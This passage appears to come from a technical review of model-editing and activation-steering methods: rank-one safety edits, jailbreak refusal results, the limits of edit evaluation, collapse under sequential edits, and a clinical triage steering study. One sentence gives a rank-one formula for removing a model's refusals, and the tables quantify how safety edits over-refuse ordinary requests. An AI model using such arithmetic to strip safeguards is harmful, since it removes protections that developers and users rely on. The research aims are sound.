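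The null space consists of the directions in which ordinary keys have no component. Let $P$ be the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector in those directions, so that $Pk_i = 0$ for every ordinary key. If the row in the edit is a multiple of $(Pk)^{\top}$, the outputs for ordinary keys can't change at all. For one fact, an edit that also reached $v$ exactly would be

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(Pk)^{\top}}{k^{\top}Pk}$$

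The drawback is that the edit can use only the part of the key that ordinary text doesn't share. Suppose keys have three numbers, the third is zero in all ordinary keys, and the edited key is (1, 0, 0.1). Then $Pk = (0, 0, 0.1)$, and the row becomes (0, 0, 10), so the edit ignores the first two numbers and multiplies the third by 10. A rephrasing whose third number is 0.05 would get only half the change. An unrelated key whose third number is 0.1 would get the full change if the sample of ordinary text had missed that key. If the edited key's third number were zero, the edit would be impossible.

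AlphaEdit avoids dividing by such small numbers by making only part of the change. For one fact, that part is the fraction $b/(1 + b)$, where $b = k^{\top}Pk$. In this example $b$ is 0.01, so the edit would make only about 1% of the change. In a real model, the size of $b$ depends on the model's keys and on how small a component must be for the operator to treat it as zero.

### From facts to behaviour

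All of these methods need a key that identifies the fact. The hospital's fault has no such key, because patients can describe an emergency in many ways. *CounterMoral* applies ROME to moral judgements by taking the key from the last token of the phrase describing an action, but this still ties the edit to a phrase.

In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) adapted AlphaEdit to make Llama-2-7B-Chat refuse harmful requests disguised by two kinds of jailbreak. They took keys from harmful prompts, values from refusals, and ordinary keys from harmless prompts. Refusals rose only from 49.9% to 50.3%. They blame the null-space constraint, which is plausible because harmful prompts may well have little in common that harmless prompts lack. But the edit changed just one layer, so we can't tell from this test how much of the failure was due to the constraint.

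Behavioural edits therefore start from a steering vector and write it into many matrices. This can't exactly reproduce constant steering, which adds the same vector to every output, because multiplying a zero input by a matrix always gives zero. The size of the push has to depend on the input, and methods differ in how they set it.

### Rank-One Safety Injection

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, compute a direction $\hat s$ as the difference of means between 50 harmful and 50 harmless instructions. They then change every matrix that writes to the residual stream, which means at least two in each layer:

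$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat s\,\bar w^{\top}$$

Here $\bar w$ is the average of the rows of $W$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. This method, called Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI), needs no gradients or second-moment matrix.

For an input $h$, the edit adds $\alpha(\bar w \cdot h)\,\hat s$ to the output. Because $\bar w$ is the average row, $\bar w \cdot h$ is the average of the numbers in the original output $Wh$. If the original output is (2, 1), the average is 1.5 and the edit pushes towards refusal, but if it is (−2, 1), the average is −0.5 and the edit pushes away from it. Nothing in the formula makes this average larger for harmful requests. ROSI is best understood as a rough form of constant steering that relies on the pushes having the right sign on average.

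It still works quite well. The next table shows results before and after the edit for four of the nine ordinary chat models in the study.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Jailbreaks that succeed (WildJailbreak) | Ordinary requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2%, 99.1% | 14.8%, 1.8% | 99.6%, 99.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8%, 100.0% | 90.7%, 36.7% | 100.0%, 99.0% |
| Yi-6B | 81.3%, 99.5% | 89.4%, 44.6% | 99.6%, 97.7% |
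| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4%, 99.3% | 91.8%, 58.8% | 98.6%, 91.4% |

Accuracy on MMLU changed by at most 0.6 percentage points in the nine models. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short texts, one model lost 4.4 points.

Abu Shairah and colleagues describe the edit's drawbacks as negligible, but whether they are depends on how common harmful requests are. The edited Qwen2.5-7B refused about five of 512 ordinary instructions. At that rate, a service that received a million requests, 100 of them harmful, would refuse about 10,000 legitimate ones. If all 100 harmful requests were jailbreaks of this kind, the edited model would stop about 54 more of them than the original model would. By comparison, Anthropic's monitor flagged 0.05% of traffic. The 512 instructions also came from a general collection, so the result is weak evidence of how often the edited model would refuse harmless requests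 that sound dangerous.

ROSI can only strengthen a direction that researchers can find in the model. Abu Shairah and colleagues tried it on four Dolphin models, whose developers had trained them to answer everything. When they applied ROSI directly, three of the four refused as many harmful requests as before or fewer. It worked when they computed the direction using a system prompt that told the model to refuse, and then removed the prompt. One model went from refusing 50% of harmful requests to 86%. Another reached 100%, but 82% of the jailbreaks in one set still succeeded against it.

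Anyone who can download a model can also use similar arithmetic to remove its refusals. Replacing each matrix $W$ with $W - \hat s\,(\hat s^{\top}W)$ is also a rank-one edit, and it removes the component of the matrix's output along $\hat s$.

### Steer2Edit

Sun and colleagues make the push depend on what each part of the model already does. They treat every attention head and every neuron in the feed-forward parts as a separate component with its own small matrix $W$. If $\hat v$ is the unit steering vector for that layer, the edit is

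$$W' = W + \lambda\,\hat v\,\frac{(W^{\top}\hat v)^{\top}}{\lVert W^{\top}\hat v\rVert}$$

For an input $h$, the added amount is proportional to $\hat v \cdot Wh$, the component's own output along the steering direction. A positive $\lambda$ therefore amplifies whatever the component writes in that direction, and a negative one reduces it. If the component writes nothing in that direction for a given input, the edit has no effect on that input. Setting $\lambda = -\lVert W^{\top}\hat v\rVert$ gives the single-component version of the edit that removes refusals.

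To choose $\lambda$, they compute the cosine $c$ between the steering vector and the component's output for an average input. The formula is

$$\lambda = \operatorname{sign}(c)\,\frac{\max(|c| - \rho\alpha,\;0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\rho$ limits the total amount of editing and $\alpha$ determines how many components stay unchanged. With $\rho = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, a component with a cosine of 0.2 gets $\lambda = 1$, one with −0.2 gets −1, and one with 0.1 stays as it was. Leaving most components alone turned out to be essential. When Sun and colleagues set $\alpha$ to zero, which edits nearly everything, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on general tasks fell to zero.

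The best edits for refusals and truthfulness mainly changed a few attention heads. Making a model reason more briefly required small changes to many neurons across the layers. The table gives the main results before and after editing. General accuracy is the average score on tests of common sense, programming and school mathematics.

| Model and goal | Success at the goal | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|
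| Llama-2-7B-Chat, refuse jailbreaks | 49.9%, 88.2% | 35.5%, 28.0% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, refuse jailbreaks | 66.6%, 97.0% | 51.8%, 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refuse jailbreaks | 73.9%, 98.2% | 76.6%, 76.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, prefer true answers | 40.3%, 53.1% | 65.8%, 62.7% |

The edit produces large gains, but it can also do a lot of damage. The 70-billion-weight Llama solved 48.3% of the mathematics problems before the edit and 26.9% after. Sun and colleagues ranked settings by success at the goal, so a milder edit would probably have done less damage. The Qwen model lost almost nothing, so the damage varies between models.

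They report that editing gives a better trade-off than steering, which their data mostly support. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 60.1% of a set of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts. Constant steering raised this to 65.8% and stopped 60.5% of the jailbreaks, while the edited model refused 66.4% of the harmless prompts and stopped 88.1% of the jailbreaks. Editing has a smaller advantage over the method of Feng and colleagues, which steers individual numbers. At one setting, that method stopped 77.2% of the jailbreaks and kept a general accuracy of 30.2%, slightly higher than the edited model's.

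The edit's effects also depend on the labels used to build the steering vector. For truthfulness, one language model had labeled Llama-3-8B's answers as true or false. When Sun and colleagues relabeled them with another model, the two sets of labels matched on 84% of the answers. An edit built from the new labels raised truthfulness slightly less, to 50.6%, but left general accuracy at 66.3%, without the earlier loss. The hospital would be similarly uncertain about its edit's effects if its nurses disagreed about which messages were emergencies.

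Neither study tested triage, where a behavioural edit would apply to every message, not just those the probe flags. If the steering vector only favours one label, as in the example from Yuan and Vlachos, the edit would build that bias into the weights. It makes sense to test the vector by steering with it first, and write it into the weights only if it passes. The hospital would then have to test the edited model again, because the strength of the edit's effect varies with the input.

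## Testing an edit beyond the fact it changed

Suppose someone has used ROME to make a model place the Space Needle in Paris. Most papers on editing would check this with three scores. *Success* (also called reliability or efficacy) is the share of edited prompts that now get the new answer. *Generality* is measured on rephrased prompts, and *locality* on other subjects. A model can do well on all three and still tell a visitor to bring dollars instead of euros for the ticket. The table adds five tests, with invented answers, that would expose this and other problems.

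| Test | Prompt | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | The Space Needle is in the city of | Paris | Seattle |
| Generality | Where do I go to see the Space Needle? | Paris | Seattle |
| Locality | Pike Place Market is in the city of | Seattle | Paris |
| Other facts about the subject | The Space Needle opened in the year | 1962 | Paris |
| Negation | The Space Needle is not in the city of | Seattle | Paris |
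| Consequences | Which currency do I need at the Space Needle? | Euros | Dollars |
| Free generation | Where is the Space Needle? | "In Paris." | "In Paris, near the Seattle waterfront." |
| General abilities | What is 17 times 6? | 102 | 17 |

### Tests that gave away part of the answer

Even the first score depends heavily on how researchers measure it. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares the standard test with ordinary question answering. The standard test uses *teacher forcing*, in which the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens whatever the model chose. Suppose the new answer is "Paris, France", treated as three tokens: "Paris", the comma and "France". If the model starts with "Seattle", the tester replaces it with "Paris" and asks for the next token. The model will probably continue with a comma and "France", scoring 67% for two correct tokens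 out of three. The tester also stops after three tokens, so a model that would have written "Paris, France, near the Seattle waterfront" scores 100%.

In the realistic test, the model receives instructions before the question and generates text until it ends the answer itself. Another language model then judges whether the answer is correct. The researchers built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three public question-answering datasets, and edited a model only on questions it had answered incorrectly. They tested six editing methods on three models with seven or eight billion weights, starting each edit from the unedited model.

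On QAEdit, average success was 95.6% in the standard test and 38.9% in the realistic one. It also fell on two older collections, from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so the drop comes mainly from the test rather than from harder questions. The paper's headline figure of 38.5% is the average of the six methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat. A slightly corrected version of ROME scored higher, at 58.5%, while GRACE, which looks up edits in a separate memory, scored 1.2%.

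The researchers also changed the test one part at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8B. Each row of the next table keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Test | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Instructions before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% |
| Model writes its own answer | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% |
| Judge instead of counting matching tokens | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% |
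| Model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% |

More than half of ROME's loss came from the last step. Many answers began correctly but then became repetitive, went off topic or added something false. An operator who needs only a one-word label can avoid much of this loss by cutting the answer short, but a patient using a chatbot reads the whole answer. The size of the drop is somewhat uncertain because ROME scored 69.1% on the same model in the main experiment.

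Single edits did little harm to unrelated answers in this study, but edits about whole events may do more. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that single ROME edits about events lowered locality in Llama-3.1-8B from 57% to 23%.

### Early findings on consequences and layers

The evidence on consequences dates from 2023 and comes from models that are now very old. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested only successful edits and related facts that the model knew beforehand. If Lionel Messi changes teams, for example, his league and country of residence may change too. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the model correctly answered about 38% of questions that combined the new fact with another one, and only 38% of questions about facts on the same subject that should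 have stayed the same.

Cohen and colleagues also tried leaving the weights unchanged and putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, this scored 29 percentage points higher than ROME on average. Prompting is therefore a strong alternative to editing, at least when there are few facts to change.

Meng and colleagues chose ROME's layer with *causal tracing*, which restores activations in a noisy run. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each at nine layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8%. ROME worked well at every layer they tried except the last, so a fact does not have to be edited where tracing locates it. Testing edits at different layers is a better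 way for an operator to choose one.

### The dispute over generalisation

In October 2025, Liu, Xu and colleagues argued in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* that edits tie the new answer to the subject's name and mostly ignore the words between the two. They made 2,000 edits with each of nine methods and then added "not" to the prompts. After MEMIT edits from CounterFact, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer to 98.2% of ordinary prompts and 69.4% of negated ones. Qwen2.5-7B completed 93.4% of the ordinary prompts with the new answer, but when asked whether the new facts were true or false, it judged only 37.3% of them true.

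They conclude that the whole basis of the field may need re-examining, but their results are more mixed. On one of their four datasets, Llama gave the new answer to only 4–8% of negated prompts. The main comparison also doesn't include an unedited model. Models of this size may often ignore "not" anyway, so editing may not have caused all of these failures.

A year later, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied to this kind of pessimism in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, where they suggest that part of the problem is what researchers have expected edits to do. The usual test has the model complete a sentence such as "The currency used at the Space Needle is the" and checks whether it immediately produces "euro". But the edit only used text about the Space Needle and Paris. Many different weight changes fit that text equally well and give different answers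 about the currency, so the edit alone can't determine the right answer. If the model instead reasons in steps, it only has to recall that the Space Needle is in Paris, and can get the rest from what it has already learned about Paris.

To test this, they edited chat models and asked them about the consequences of the new fact in an ordinary conversation. A language model rated how well each answer agreed with the new fact, and they converted the ratings to a 0–100 scale. After editing with ROME, Llama-3.1-8B scored 55, Mistral-7B 65 and Qwen3.5-9B 66, while the unedited models scored between 3 and 6. The edited Qwen reasoned step by step in 81% of the correct answers they analysed. Most of its answers received either full marks (57%) or zero (24%).

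This is good evidence that the older tests underestimate what an edited chat model can do. It fits with the Mirage study, even though realistic testing lowered the scores there, because a model that writes freely can spoil a correct answer but can also work out a consequence that it couldn't produce in one word.

The argument doesn't remove the other problems. In the same experiments, Ye, Yang and colleagues asked for other facts about the edited subject. In 51–67% of cases, depending on the model, ROME made the new answer more probable than the right one. For example, an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris could make "Paris" more probable than the correct year as the completion of "The Space Needle opened in the year". They measured this with the old sentence-completion format, so it may happen less often in conversation.

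Reasoning can also undo an edit. *CRANE* (2026) describes a model that takes images as well as text and had been edited to identify a library in Mexico as Brasenose College, Oxford. The edited model passed the test with teacher forcing, but when it reasoned freely about a photograph, it recognised the real building and rejected the edit. In the hospital, a chatbot that explains its answers could work out an edit's consequences, but a triage model that writes only "urgent" or "routine" has no intermediate steps in which to do so.

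### Why repeated edits break a model

All of this concerns models with one or a few edits, or with edits made in large batches. An operator who fixes faults as they turn up instead edits the same model one fault at a time, so the hundredth edit is made to a model that already contains 99.

Each edit changes the output for other keys in proportion to their overlap with the edited key. Suppose the key for every later edit has an overlap of 0.01 with the key for the Space Needle. If 1,000 edits are equally large and all in the same direction, they shift the Space Needle's output by ten times the change one edit makes at its own key. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel and the total is about $0.01 \times \sqrt{1000}$, or 0.3 times that change. Either way, the model may start to lose the earlier edit, along with facts that nobody edited.

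Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, identify a second problem, which is that the weights grow. The norm $\lVert W \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If we replace the second-moment matrix in ROME's formula with the identity, the norm after edit $n$ is given by

$$\lVert W_n\rVert^2 = \lVert W_{n-1}\rVert^2 + \frac{\lVert v_n\rVert^2 - \lVert W_{n-1}k_n\rVert^2}{\lVert k_n\rVert^2}$$

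So the norm grows whenever the new value $v_n$ is longer than the output it replaces. For example, if $W$ is the two-by-two identity matrix and the key is (1, 0), writing the value (0, 2) raises the squared norm from 2 to 5. In real models, new values tended to be longer than the old outputs, and larger weights led the optimisation to find even longer values for the next edit. This feedback makes the growth roughly exponential. If each edit raised the squared norm by 0.5%, 1,000 edits would multiply it by 147.

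Outputs unrelated to the edits then drift. The researchers recorded activations on 1,000 unrelated prompts. After 100 MEMIT edits the activations had shifted, and after 500 they had moved much further and become more scattered. The later layers then receive inputs unlike any from training, which probably explains why a model can lose its general abilities along with the edited facts.

In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues derive an upper limit on the norm after a series of edits. The limit grows in proportion to the number of edits if each edit ignores the earlier ones, as in ROME and MEMIT. It grows only with the logarithm of that number if the editor protects the keys of earlier edits, as AlphaEdit does. It stays fixed for their own method, which reproduces a single batch edit. These results assume that keys and corrections stay below a certain size, an assumption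 that may fail when a model is close to collapse.

### Newer editors after thousands of edits

In *HoReN*, Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) compared several editors on a sequence of ZsRE questions. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B after 1,000 edits. The first three methods change the model's weights, while the others leave them unchanged and store the edits separately.

| Method | Success | Generality | Locality |
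|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| AlphaEdit | 97% | 92% | 74% |
| UltraEdit | 88% | 86% | 54% |
| WISE | 62% | 59% | 99% |
| GRACE | 99% | 5% | 100% |
| HoReN | 99% | 93% | 99% |

ROME's success rate was only 4% after 100 edits. AlphaEdit lasted much longer, but its locality fell to 65% after 2,000 edits and 3% after 5,000.

*Norm Anchors* addresses this by rescaling every new value to the typical length for edits to the original model. After all 20,877 CounterFact edits, Llama-3-8B reached 98% success and 83% generality with this change, compared with 66% and 59% with AlphaEdit. On Qwen2.5-7B the benefit was smaller, and generality was slightly lower than AlphaEdit's. Locality in Llama still fell from 90% before editing to 60%. Locality only measures whether the old answer remains more probable than the new one, so guessing would score 50%. The edits had evidently damaged many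 similar facts.

The batch-equivalent method of Liu, Liu and colleagues also limited weight growth. Between 1,000 and 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B, the norm of the fastest-growing layer rose only from 170 to 212. Locality scores were already low after 1,000 edits, at 11%, and fell to 9% after 10,000, though they are hard to interpret without a score for the unedited model.

These are large improvements on ROME, but they don't guarantee that the rest of the model still works. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits with each of five combinations of model and method. Three of the five fell to chance on MMLU, while edit success stayed at 100% and locality looked fine. Edits written as longer free text can do damage sooner. In the *ManiEdit* (2026) tests, two earlier methods reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy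 on three language tasks to almost zero within 100 edits, while the paper's own method kept it close to the original for 500.

Anand also found damage that didn't show up in MMLU scores. He gave models a passage that contradicted a fact learned in training and measured how strongly they preferred one answer to the other. After 1,000 edits by a cautious form of fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score was unchanged, but these preferences varied 36% less between facts, so the model distinguished less sharply between cases. In the most confident quarter of a model's decisions, the error rate rose from 22% to 34%. This would matter to a hospital whose model has to judge when to rely on retrieved guidelines.

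### Memories that miss rephrasings

GRACE has the opposite problem from ROME. It stores each edit as a key and a value, and applies the value only when the activations for a new prompt fall within a small distance of the key. Almost no unrelated prompts come that close, so locality is nearly perfect, but most rephrasings don't come close enough either. A GRACE edit might give "Paris" for "The Space Needle is in the city of" but still give "Seattle" for "Where do I go to see the Space Needle?"

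HoReN keeps this design but compares only the directions of the activations. In an experiment with 1,000 edits, this raised generality from 7% to 33%. Before checking for a match, HoReN also moves each new prompt's vector slightly towards the stored keys it most resembles, which raised generality to 93%. If one key dominates, a rephrasing with a cosine of 0.80 to that key moves to about 0.84 and can pass a threshold of 0.82. In such cases, the step works much like lowering the threshold. The experiment kept the threshold fixed, so it would be worth testing how much of the gain a lower threshold could achieve by itself.

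HoReN's scores all stayed above 89% after 50,000 edits to Llama-3.1-8B. On WikiBigEdit, a harder collection whose locality questions share subjects and relations with the edits, generality was about 76% and locality was between 63% and 68%. HoReN's success scores may also overstate how well it works in free generation. Fang and colleagues report 99% success for GRACE, which is close to GRACE's standard score in the Mirage study, where its realistic score was almost zero. HoReN also adds about four million numbers per 1,000 edits, and the serving software has to search the memory during each run.

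### Before the first edit and before the hundredth

Suppose the hospital edits the model to change the number it gives for the emergency line. Before accepting the edit, staff should ask for the number in the live system, with the usual system prompt, and read the complete answers. They should phrase the question as patients do, ask whether the old number still works, and ask whom to call if someone collapses at home. They should also ask for other departments' numbers and the emergency line's opening hours, which should not change. Running the same questions on the unedited model will show which mistakes are new. The hospital should also compare the edit with a system prompt that contains the new number, and use the prompt instead if it works as well.

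Staff need to repeat the test questions for the first 99 edits before accepting the hundredth. When Yang, Sun and colleagues made 100 MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B in five batches of 20, success on the first batch fell sharply as they added later batches. The hospital should also rerun its triage cases and a test of general abilities, and try questions with retrieved documents, including some wrong documents. Recording the norm of every edited matrix takes seconds and needs no test questions. Accelerating growth in these norms is a reason to stop editing.

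Redoing the whole batch from the original file is still safer, and the hospital should keep the last accepted version in case the new one fails. Applying ROME 100 times in a row is not realistic. When Fang and colleagues did this on Qwen2.5-7B, the model that Basu and colleagues used for triage, they got 51% success and 32% locality.

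## A clinical triage experiment on steering and probes

In March 2026, Basu and colleagues published a test of almost exactly the repair the hospital needs. They took two frozen models that missed dangerous cases in patients' messages and tried to correct the misses by changing the models' activations. They did not try a rank-one edit or any other change to the weights.

The 400 test cases were the physician's 200 vignettes and the 200 real messages, and 144 of them contained a hazard. The model was asked whether each message, described in the prompt as shared by a care coordinator, contained a clinical hazard that needed action. It answered in up to 300 tokens of free text. A program counted a hazard as caught if the answer contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "same day".

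Of the 132 hazards in the vignettes, 37 concerned privacy or prescription adherence rather than emergencies. A good answer about privacy may contain none of the phrases the program looked for, so some of the answers counted as misses could be reasonable.

Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct caught 65 of the 144 hazards, and Steerling-8B caught 51. The table shows how many misses each intervention corrected and how many correct detections it lost. The Steerling rows cover only the 132 hazards in the vignettes.

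| Intervention | Misses corrected | Detections lost | Hazards caught, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 47, 39 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | 47, 44 |
| Qwen, sparse-autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 65, 65 |
| Qwen, activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 65, 65 |
| Qwen, activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 65, 76 |
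| Qwen, steering vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 65, 65 |
| Qwen, steering vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | 65, 80 |
| Qwen, random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 65, 65 |
| Qwen, random vector, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | 65, 59 |

### Steering concepts and features

Steerling computes an activation between 0 and 1 for each of 33,732 named concepts, and an operator can overwrite these values. For each case, Basu and colleagues picked the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between caught and missed hazards, and set those activations to various fixed levels. The best level was zero, which is odd because switching off concepts associated with hazards shouldn't help a model find hazards.

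Basu and colleagues attribute this to the named concepts having little influence on the output. Almost all activations (99.92%) were below 0.01, and the chosen concepts' activations averaged 0.053 in caught cases and 0.051 in missed ones. Guide Labs, the model's developer, reports in its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that concepts supply over 84% of the contribution to each token. Both could be true, because the 84% figure includes about 100,000 further concepts discovered during training, which Basu and colleagues did not steer.

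In the control with random concepts, 55 of the 132 answers changed. Setting 20 random concepts to zero should change almost nothing, because nearly all concepts already have activations close to zero. Random sampling may be a simpler explanation for the changes. The baseline run sampled tokens at random according to their probabilities, and if the steered runs did too, many answers would have changed without any steering. Steerling also had little triage ability to repair. It is a base model, without the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions, and it flagged 35% of hazards and 30% of harmless cases. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether steering can work.

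For Qwen, the researchers trained their own sparse autoencoder on layer 14 of 28, using 62,662 token activations from the 400 cases. They found 3,695 features associated with hazards. Setting the top 20 to their average level in caught cases, and then to twice that level, changed none of the answers.

Basu and colleagues think the later layers compensated for the change. That's possible, although adding a vector at layer 23 did change some answers. The average token also had 1,455 active features, so overwriting 20 may have been too small a change. A software fault could also have kept the change from reaching the model, which would fit the finding that random features had no effect either. Making a change that should certainly alter the text would help check for such a fault. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, did this by steering a model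 towards refusal with the same code. Basu and colleagues report no such check.

### Steering from missed to caught hazards

The third approach started with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's last matrix to the activations at an earlier layer to see which tokens would score highest. Words such as "911" and "emergency" never ranked high. At the last layer, their average rank was 13,380 for caught hazards and 16,370 for missed ones, out of 152,064 tokens. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model represents hazards in a distributed way that doesn't show up in particular words. But they looked at the position where the model generates the first word of its answer, and even an answer that recommends calling 911 rarely begins with "911".

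The ranks differed most between caught and missed hazards at layer 22. There the researchers took the difference between their mean activations, scaled it to length 1 and added it at the last token. They called this activation patching. The fourth approach used the same formula at layer 23, so the two methods are nearly identical, and their results are similar.

At strength 10, the vector at layer 23 raised the number of hazards caught to

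$$65 - 4 + 19 = 80$$

or 56% of the 144, compared with 45% before. The steered model still missed 64. Basu and colleagues suggest that whether the model acts on a hazard depends on several factors, which a single direction can't capture.

The design may also have limited the gain. The researchers call 1 the standard strength, but their vector has length 1, so this may be a tiny push. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, like Herbster and colleagues, instead defines a strength of 1 as the whole distance between the two group means. The net gain in hazards caught was still rising, from 10 at strength 5 to 15 at strength 10, and the researchers tried nothing stronger.

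The experiment also didn't include steering along the direction that separates hazards from harmless cases, which had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the vector used. The probe averaged activations over the whole input, while the steering changed only the last token. So the experiment didn't directly test whether the information found by the probe could correct the answers.

### Whether the gain is real

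If each of the 23 changed answers had been equally likely to go either way, a split as uneven as 19 to 4 would occur only about 0.3% of the time. The vector probably had an effect, but that doesn't mean it improved the model's triage.

The biggest problem is that Basu and colleagues don't report how many new false alarms the steering caused. Qwen left 79 hazards and 216 harmless cases unflagged. Flagging 19% of these at random would also catch 15 more hazards on average and add about 41 false alarms to the existing 40. A vector that merely favours alarming phrases could produce the same gain, much like the vector that favoured "contradiction" in Yuan and Vlachos's experiment.

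Some corrections may only be changes of wording. The better scoring program mentioned earlier credits the unsteered Qwen with catching 105 hazards instead of 65, so about 40 of the 79 misses had recommended action in words that the first program didn't recognise. The first program did treat steered and unsteered answers alike, as Basu and colleagues argue, but if steering changed one of these answers to "call your doctor", it would count a correction even though the advice was the same. In principle, all 19 corrections could be of this kind.

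The researchers also used the same 144 hazards to build the vector, compare strengths and test it, which can make steering look more effective than it is. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a direction meant to predict when Llama-3.2-1B would give in to a user's objections had an AUROC of 0.708 on the questions used to build it, but 0.548 in cross-validation. The hospital should expect a smaller gain on new messages.

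The same problem affects the inference that the activations encode whether the model will act on the information it has. Basu and colleagues base this on the vector, which separated caught from missed hazards with an AUROC of 0.814, but they describe cross-validation only for the probe. The vector might also just separate kinds of hazard. Steerling, for example, caught seven of nine paediatric emergencies but none of ten problems with reconciling medication lists. If Qwen's misses were similarly uneven, a vector that tracked the kind of hazard would partly separate missed hazards from caught ones.

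The random control is incomplete because the computing budget ran out before the run at strength 10. At strength 5, the random vector lost six hazards overall while the steering vector gained ten, so the direction probably matters. The software also sampled tokens in the original run but always took the most probable one in the steered runs, so some answers might have changed even without a vector. That could be why, at strength 1, the steering vector and the random vector each corrected as many answers as it spoiled.

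### How well the probe really did

A fairer comparison than the reported gap of 53 percentage points looks at how many hazards the probe and the model each catch at the same false positive rate. Qwen's was $f = 40/256$, or about 0.156. Suppose a classifier with AUROC $A$ catches a share $t$ of hazards at that rate. At any stricter threshold it catches at most $t$, so it loses at least $f(1-t)$ of the possible AUROC. Therefore

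$$t \ge 1 - \frac{1-A}{f} = 1 - \frac{0.018}{0.156} \approx 0.88$$

At the false-alarm rate where Qwen caught 45% of the hazards, the probe must have caught at least 88%. Qwen caught 73% with the better scoring program, though that program may also have counted more false alarms. Either way, the probe did better than Qwen on these cases.

It may have done so partly by recognising where a case came from, which would be enough for the AUROC of about 0.83 mentioned earlier. To see why, pair each of the 144 hazards with each of the 256 harmless cases, which makes 36,864 pairs. A classifier that gave every vignette a higher score than every real message would order $132 \times 188 = 24{,}816$ pairs correctly. It would tie on the $132 \times 68 + 12 \times 188 = 11{,}232$ pairs from the same source, and ties count as half, so its AUROC would be

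$$\frac{24{,}816 + 5{,}616}{36{,}864} \approx 0.83$$

Flagging every vignette would also produce only 80 errors in total, fewer than Qwen's 119.

The study reports the two models' results separately for vignettes and real messages, but gives only an overall AUROC for the probe. At 0.982, the probe ordered about 680 pairs wrongly. Its AUROC on vignettes would be 0.92 even if all of these were pairs of vignettes, so it clearly detected more than whether a message was a vignette or real. If all of them were pairs of real messages, its AUROC on real messages would be only 0.70. The AUROC on real messages matters more to the hospital, and it could be anywhere between 0.70 and 1.

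The probe may also have needed little of the model's processing. At layer 0, the earliest one tested, it already had an AUROC of 0.964. Activations that early, averaged over a message, mostly reflect which words the message contains. The later layers roughly halved the number of wrongly ordered pairs, but a classifier that counted words might do nearly as well, and Basu and colleagues don't report one for comparison.

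### A poorly chosen threshold

A model can rank patients well and still miss emergencies if it recommends urgent care only when it is nearly certain. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues argue in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) that this explains much of the poor triage found in ChatGPT Health, a consumer service. In an earlier test, the service caught 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of non-emergency patients to emergency care.

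The researchers asked several models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. The probabilities had AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99. In standard decision theory, if a missed emergency costs $C_{\text{miss}}$ and an unnecessary referral costs $C_{\text{false}}$, a model should refer the patient whenever

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

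If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, caught roughly 50% more emergencies, with no increase in unnecessary referrals, when told plainly in the prompt that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral. Lowering the referral threshold alone would normally increase both, so the instruction may also have made the model's decisions more consistent with its own estimates. Yamin and colleagues could not test the service itself, which had since changed.

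Threshold choice probably can't explain all of Qwen's misses, because the probe caught far more hazards at the same false positive rate. Stating the costs might not work on Qwen, because GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly responded to them when they answered without reasoning first. But the hospital can try it in an afternoon, and Basu and colleagues tested a safety-focused prompt only on Steerling. The hospital could also ask its model for a probability and have software apply a threshold chosen from messages its own doctors have reviewed. Yamin and colleagues say this can work even if the probabilities are systematically too high or too low, provided they rank patients well.

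### Other cases of information without action

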